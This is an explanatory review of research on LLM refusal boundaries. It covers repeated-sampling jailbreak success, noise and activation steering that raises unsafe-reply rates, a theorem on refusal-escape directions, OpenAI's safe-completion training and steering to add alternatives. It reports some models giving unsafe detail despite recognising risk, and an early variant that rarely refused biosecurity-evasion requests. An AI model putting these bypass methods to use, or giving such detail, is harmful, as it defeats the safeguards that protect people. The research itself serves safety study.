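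Temperature is a better test. Under the margin formula, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would cut a 2% chance of compliance to about 0.04%. In the trap model, temperature affects only the ridge, so the chance would fall to 0.25%. Biroli predicted success rates at four other temperatures using data collected at T = 1. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller when A was independent of temperature than when temperature scaled the whole barrier. The margin formula, which uses only the first token, therefore seems too simple for rare harmful answers, perhaps because these also depend on many later tokens.

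The spread between requests also explains why success does not grow at a fixed rate. Earlier work described the share of requests that withstand N tries as a power law, in which each doubling of N reduces the share by the same factor. In Biroli's data the factor changes with N. Tries succeed first on requests with low barriers, and the remaining share then depends on those with high barriers. On a finite test set, the curve eventually depends only on the single request with the highest barrier.

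The model has five parameters, which were fitted on up to 100 variations of each prompt. Its predictions for up to 10,000 variations were off by a factor of about 1.2 in two Qwen models, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for an earlier formula. The barrier seems to come mostly from training. The judge flagged about half of the replies from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as unsafe, while the typical barrier in the chat version corresponds to an unsafe rate of roughly 1%.

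### Moving one internal coordinate

If the version of a prompt sets the height of the ridge, that height should be detectable in the model's activations before the reply begins. Biroli trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the last token of the prompt. On new prompts, the probe explained 69% of the variation in success between versions of the same prompt.

To test whether this coordinate matters, Biroli adjusted the random noise that created each variation so that the probe's reading moved up or down. The noise changed by less than 2% of its size, and the adjusted noise was as likely to occur as the original. The table shows the share of replies flagged as unsafe, with the coordinate's shift in units of its natural standard deviation:

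| Shift of the coordinate | −1.9 | −1.2 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged as unsafe | 1.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

A shift of about one standard deviation raised the rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and a similar shift in the opposite direction lowered it to 2.2%. Adjusting the noise by a larger amount in a random direction left the rate at 5.8% to 5.9%. The rate rises steadily, with no sign of a step, although each figure is an average over 30 prompts and four variations of each prompt.

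The coordinate probably does not cause the change by itself. When Biroli steered the activation directly along the same direction, a push of one standard deviation had only about a thirtieth of the effect of adjusting the input. Adjusting the input must therefore change other things in the network too, and the coordinate mostly reflects them. Direct steering worked with much larger pushes, a quarter to half of the activation's length.

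The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. In a blind check of 500 replies from the same model, a person agreed with 14% of the main judge's harmful labels and 79% of a stricter judge's. Under the stricter judge, the starting rate of harmful replies was 0.7%. It fell to 0.1% after the downward shift and rose to 1.8% after the largest upward one, which is the same pattern at about a tenth of the main judge's rates.

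Another weakness of the downward result is that Biroli excluded a few cases in which the activation became about 20 times its normal length, and including them cancels the fall to 2.2%. The main judge flagged most replies in these cases, but the stricter judge flagged almost none, so the main judge was probably reacting to garbled text.

### Can training remove every escape route?

Small changes in activations, pictures and noise can weaken refusal. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that even if better training could make a model completely immune to these changes, the model would probably be less useful.

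Their argument is about refusal-escape directions, which are small changes to the input that push a model towards answering without changing how harmful it rates the request. Suppose a request has a harm rating x and an unrelated feature y, and the model refuses when the margin 4x − y is positive. A harmful request at x = 1 and y = 0 has a margin of 4, so the model refuses. Raising y to 5 lowers the margin to −1, and the model answers even though x has not changed. The margin's sensitivity to the two features is (4, −1). Removing the harm component leaves (0, −1), and the escape direction is its opposite, (0, 1), because raising y lowers the margin. If refusal depended on harm alone, the remainder would be zero and there would be no escape direction.

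The argument first assumes that, near any harmful input, some directions affect the model's assessment of harm and small movements at right angles to them do not. It treats the input as a list of continuous numbers, although real prompts consist of discrete tokens.

Chen and colleagues then prove that every escape direction is a sum of contributions from the network's parts. Some of these come from fixed parts of the design, such as normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size. If x is the harm reading and y is an unrelated feature, raising y from 1 to 2 while x stays at 1 lowers the rescaled x from 0.71 to 0.45. Training cannot remove such contributions directly, so the attention heads and MLPs would have to cancel them while still producing ordinary answers.

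The second assumption is that all the functions involved are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function that equals x² on a short interval must equal x² everywhere, so it cannot equal x on another interval. Similarly, exact cancellation around harmful requests would determine what the attention heads and MLPs do around harmless ones. If useful answers require them to behave differently there, no setting of the weights can allow both exact cancellation and useful answers.

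The argument depends on the two demands differing, which Chen and colleagues consider very likely but do not prove for actual models. It also requires the harmful and harmless inputs to lie in one connected region where the functions are analytic. In networks that switch abruptly between components, such as those that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, the argument applies only within a region where the routing is the same.

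An even larger limitation is that the theorem covers only the exact elimination of escape directions. An analytic function can be arbitrarily close to one constant in one region and to a different constant in another. For example, 1/(1 + exp(−50x)) is analytic, yet it is about 0.00000000001 at x = −0.5 and almost exactly 1 at x = 0.5. A model could therefore have escape directions too weak to matter and lose almost no usefulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing these directions below some level may be enough, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much usefulness the model would lose as a result.

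The experiments took successful jailbreaks from five methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, and moved the input gradually from each plain harmful request to its jailbreak. In a substantial share of cases, the first harmful answer came in the first half of the path, and in many it came within the first 5%. Nearly all of the shift towards answering was along the escape directions.

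Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. Chen and colleagues defined the harm direction as whatever the model's reply was most sensitive to in the plain request, so the escape direction is zero there. They then added empty positions to make room for the jailbreak's extra tokens, and any sensitivity at those positions counts as an escape by definition. A separate harm probe would show whether the model's reading of harm stays constant along the way. To learn how immunity affects ordinary answers, researchers could train models to suppress these directions by increasing amounts and record both attack success and the quality of those answers.

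## Training on safe answers instead of refuse-or-comply

Most safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse, and so do the repairs based on the refusal cliff or on later token positions. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI instead used safe-completion training, which rewards the model for how safe and useful its answer is. If yes-or-no training labels are one cause of abrupt refusals, changing them should make refusals less abrupt.

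### Why two labels favour a sharp boundary

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its reply matches a request's label, "refuse" or "answer", and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that the label is "refuse", given everything the model can tell about the request. If the model refuses with probability P, its average reward is

Pp + (1 − P)(1 − p)

With p = 0.51, always refusing earns 0.51, tossing a coin earns 0.50 and always answering earns 0.49. Refusing every time is therefore slightly better, while at p = 0.49 answering every time is. Reinforcement learning on this reward pushes the refusal rate towards a jump from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, even if p rises gradually with harm.

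Training a model to imitate labelled examples has a different optimum, P = p, so disputed labels would produce a gradual curve. But developers label requests according to a written policy, and if they apply it consistently, p is close to 0 or 1 except right at the policy's boundary.

Refuse-or-comply training works worst for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse or comply, fully answered the prompt worded like an engineering problem but flatly refused the one that began by asking how to do it. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so o3 was responding to the apparent intent. However,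 this is a single example that OpenAI chose to make the point.

### Three kinds of reply and a graded reward

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the supervised stage, OpenAI adds the relevant safety policy to each prompt, and a reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt without the policy. OpenAI previously told the model to either comply or refuse. It now gives the model three options: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives.

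In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own replies and earns a reward for each:

reward = h × s

Here s is the safety score, which is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and between 0 and 1 for a mild one. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful if it does the task, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives.

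Take a dual-use request with these invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The partial answer earns the most, and the refusal still beats the full answer.

This reward alone doesn't remove the step, because it also favours giving the single best reply every time. If the full answer gets gradually safer across a series of requests while the other scores stay the same, it becomes the best reply as soon as its safety passes 0.54, and the model should then switch to it completely.

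The step disappears only if the model can vary how much detail it gives. Let d be the share of the detail it provides, and suppose that h = d and s = 1 − qd, where q is the danger of the full detail. The reward, d(1 − qd), is highest at d = 1/(2q), or at d = 1 if q is below 0.5. The best share of detail then falls smoothly, from 100% at q = 0.5 to 83% at q = 0.6 and 50% at q = 1. Training might produce this sliding scale, or it might produce three separate modes with thresholds between them, because the supervised stage trains the model on separate modes.

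The policy also keeps one hard cut-off based on the input. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse, even if the information is general enough that it would otherwise be allowed.

### Results by intent

OpenAI made two comparisons. In the controlled one, two models similar to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and these differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and scored the replies. It scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe replies. The table shows how the model with safe-completion training compared with the other one:

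| Apparent intent | Safety: controlled | Safety: GPT-5 and o3 | Helpfulness: controlled | Helpfulness: GPT-5 and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 percentage points higher | Over 1 point higher | Much higher |

Unsafe replies were also less severe in both comparisons. On malicious prompts, a smaller share of them were high-severity and a larger share were low-severity. On benign and dual-use prompts, they shifted from moderate towards low or negligible severity. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

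People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time, the other model's more helpful 30% of the time, and the two equally helpful the rest of the time.

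The largest gain was in helpfulness on malicious prompts, but this is weak evidence that the boundary became more gradual. On OpenAI's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that adds safety information scores 2, and one that offers good alternatives can score 3. A model could therefore gain a point or more by adding safety information or alternatives while refusing exactly the same requests. The dual-use result is more informative. In the controlled pair, safety improved without a loss of helpfulness, so the old labels had evidently caused some of the unsafe answers.

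### Did refusals become less abrupt?

None of these experiments measured steepness. OpenAI did not plot the refusal rate, or the amount of detail in a reply, against requests of gradually increasing harm. It also published GPT-5's reply to only one of the two firework prompts, so the example doesn't show whether the gap between the replies closed.

GPT-5.2 provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model's safety training as largely the same as GPT-5's. In Gondil's test, many of GPT-5.2's replies were partial refusals, and it gave mixed answers to about twice as many requests as either Claude model. A less abrupt boundary would produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the companies' models.

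A model whose answers look graded could also still have an abrupt refusal threshold. GPT-5's reply to the firework prompt opens with "Sorry" and then offers general guidance and several other kinds of help. Its reasoning before the reply includes "we must refuse politely". The model may have made a yes-or-no decision first and then written a more useful refusal.

Checking would require access to the activations, and OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights. No published study seems to have examined the activations of a model with safe-completion training. The usual tools would also need some adapting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines the refusal direction by two groups of prompts, which can't show whether partial answers lie between them or somewhere else. A researcher could instead train two copies of an open model, one on two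 labels and one on the graded reward, and compare how their refusal margins change over the same series of requests. If both margins jumped at the same point, the graded reward would have changed only the text.

### Small changes of wording still matter

An outside test suggests that partial answers also have an abrupt boundary, between safe and unsafe detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, with five wordings of each dual-use version. On average, the replies to the five wordings were all safe for 53% of the tasks, all unsafe for 21% and mixed for 25%.

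Random sampling could account for many of the mixed results, since the commercial models ran at their default temperatures. If every reply had a 90% chance of being safe regardless of wording, 41% of the tasks would be mixed.

GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had the highest average score for usefulness, although it also wrote the prompts. Its usefulness varied by 0.27 across the five wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.08 when Uppaal and colleagues counted just the safe replies. They conclude that dual-use prompts lie close to the model's safety boundary. Their scoring exaggerates the jump at that boundary because any unsafe reply gets zero, so a single unsafe detail can lower a reply's score from 0.7 to 0 even if the text hardly changes.

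They then asked each model what kind of reply would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts that had drawn unsafe replies. GPT-5.4 often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, so it seems to have recognised the risk and given unsafe detail anyway. But asking the question encourages caution, so the model may not have made the same judgement when it first answered.

High-level answers were not reliably safe either. Averaged over the models, 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Models may give high-level answers mainly to riskier prompts, which would make them look worse than they are. Still, high-level answers are one of the three kinds of reply that OpenAI's supervised stage teaches.

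### Keeping the boundary and improving the refusal

*ALTSTEER* instead leaves the refusal boundary where it is and uses steering, without any training, to add explanations and alternatives to refusals.

The method first measures the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the prompt and a refusal direction, averaged over all layers. If the average is above zero, it steers the reply with the refusal direction and a second vector that pushes towards offering alternatives. To get the second vector, it takes the model's activations when told to refuse with a reason and a safe alternative, subtracts its activations when told to refuse in one short sentence, and removes any component along the refusal direction. As the reply goes on, the method weakens the push towards refusal and strengthens the push towards alternatives. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength falls from 1.5 to 0.75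 by token 128, while the strength of the second vector rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's replies that offered an explanation or alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, while the refusal rate on each set changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. But the share of replies with alternatives that contained harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%, or from about 2% to 13% of all replies. The true increase is probably smaller, because unsteered replies that simply complied, without an alternative, aren't counted.

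The timing of the steering affects whether replies offer alternatives. When the researchers steered only towards refusal for the first sentence and only towards alternatives afterwards, just 11% to 12% of replies offered any. The model may have stopped early because a one-sentence refusal is already a complete reply. With the gradual schedule, similarity to the refusal direction started at about 0.1, crossed zero around token 25 and settled near −0.05 as the text moved from declining to offering other help. The refusal signal can therefore fall below zero partway through a reply that still refuses the request.

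*ALTSTEER* also shows why replies that fall between refusal and compliance are poor evidence about the mechanism behind them. Its steering switches on at an exact cut-off, but most of the resulting replies to harmful requests contain explanations or alternatives, so someone who read only those replies could easily conclude that the system had no cut-off.

Qwen2.5-7B comes closer to a natural example. Without steering, 90% of its replies to harmful requests offered an explanation or alternative. The same internal signal was above zero for 81% of harmful prompts, and 99% of the prompts above zero were harmful. So the signal still separates harmful from harmless prompts, even in a model that rarely gives a bare refusal. But the harmless prompts seem to have been mostly maths problems, so the result doesn't show how the signal behaves for requests near the threshold.

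### Partial answers in current models

OpenAI's recent documents still include both refusal and safe completion. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, describes categories of request that "require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions and uses the safe completion rate as its main measure. That rate is the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies allow, so a bare refusal counts as much as a careful partial answer. The card separately reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer unnecessary caveats than earlier models.

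OpenAI still trains Astra to refuse some requests, but the refusal boundary can now vary by user. For users flagged as potentially high risk, Astra can apply a more conservative boundary that covers more dual-use requests. OpenAI still aims for Astra to refuse forbidden cybersecurity requests outright, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of them on its own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

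A model's refusals of a whole category of requests can still switch on or off between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the separate safety classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.
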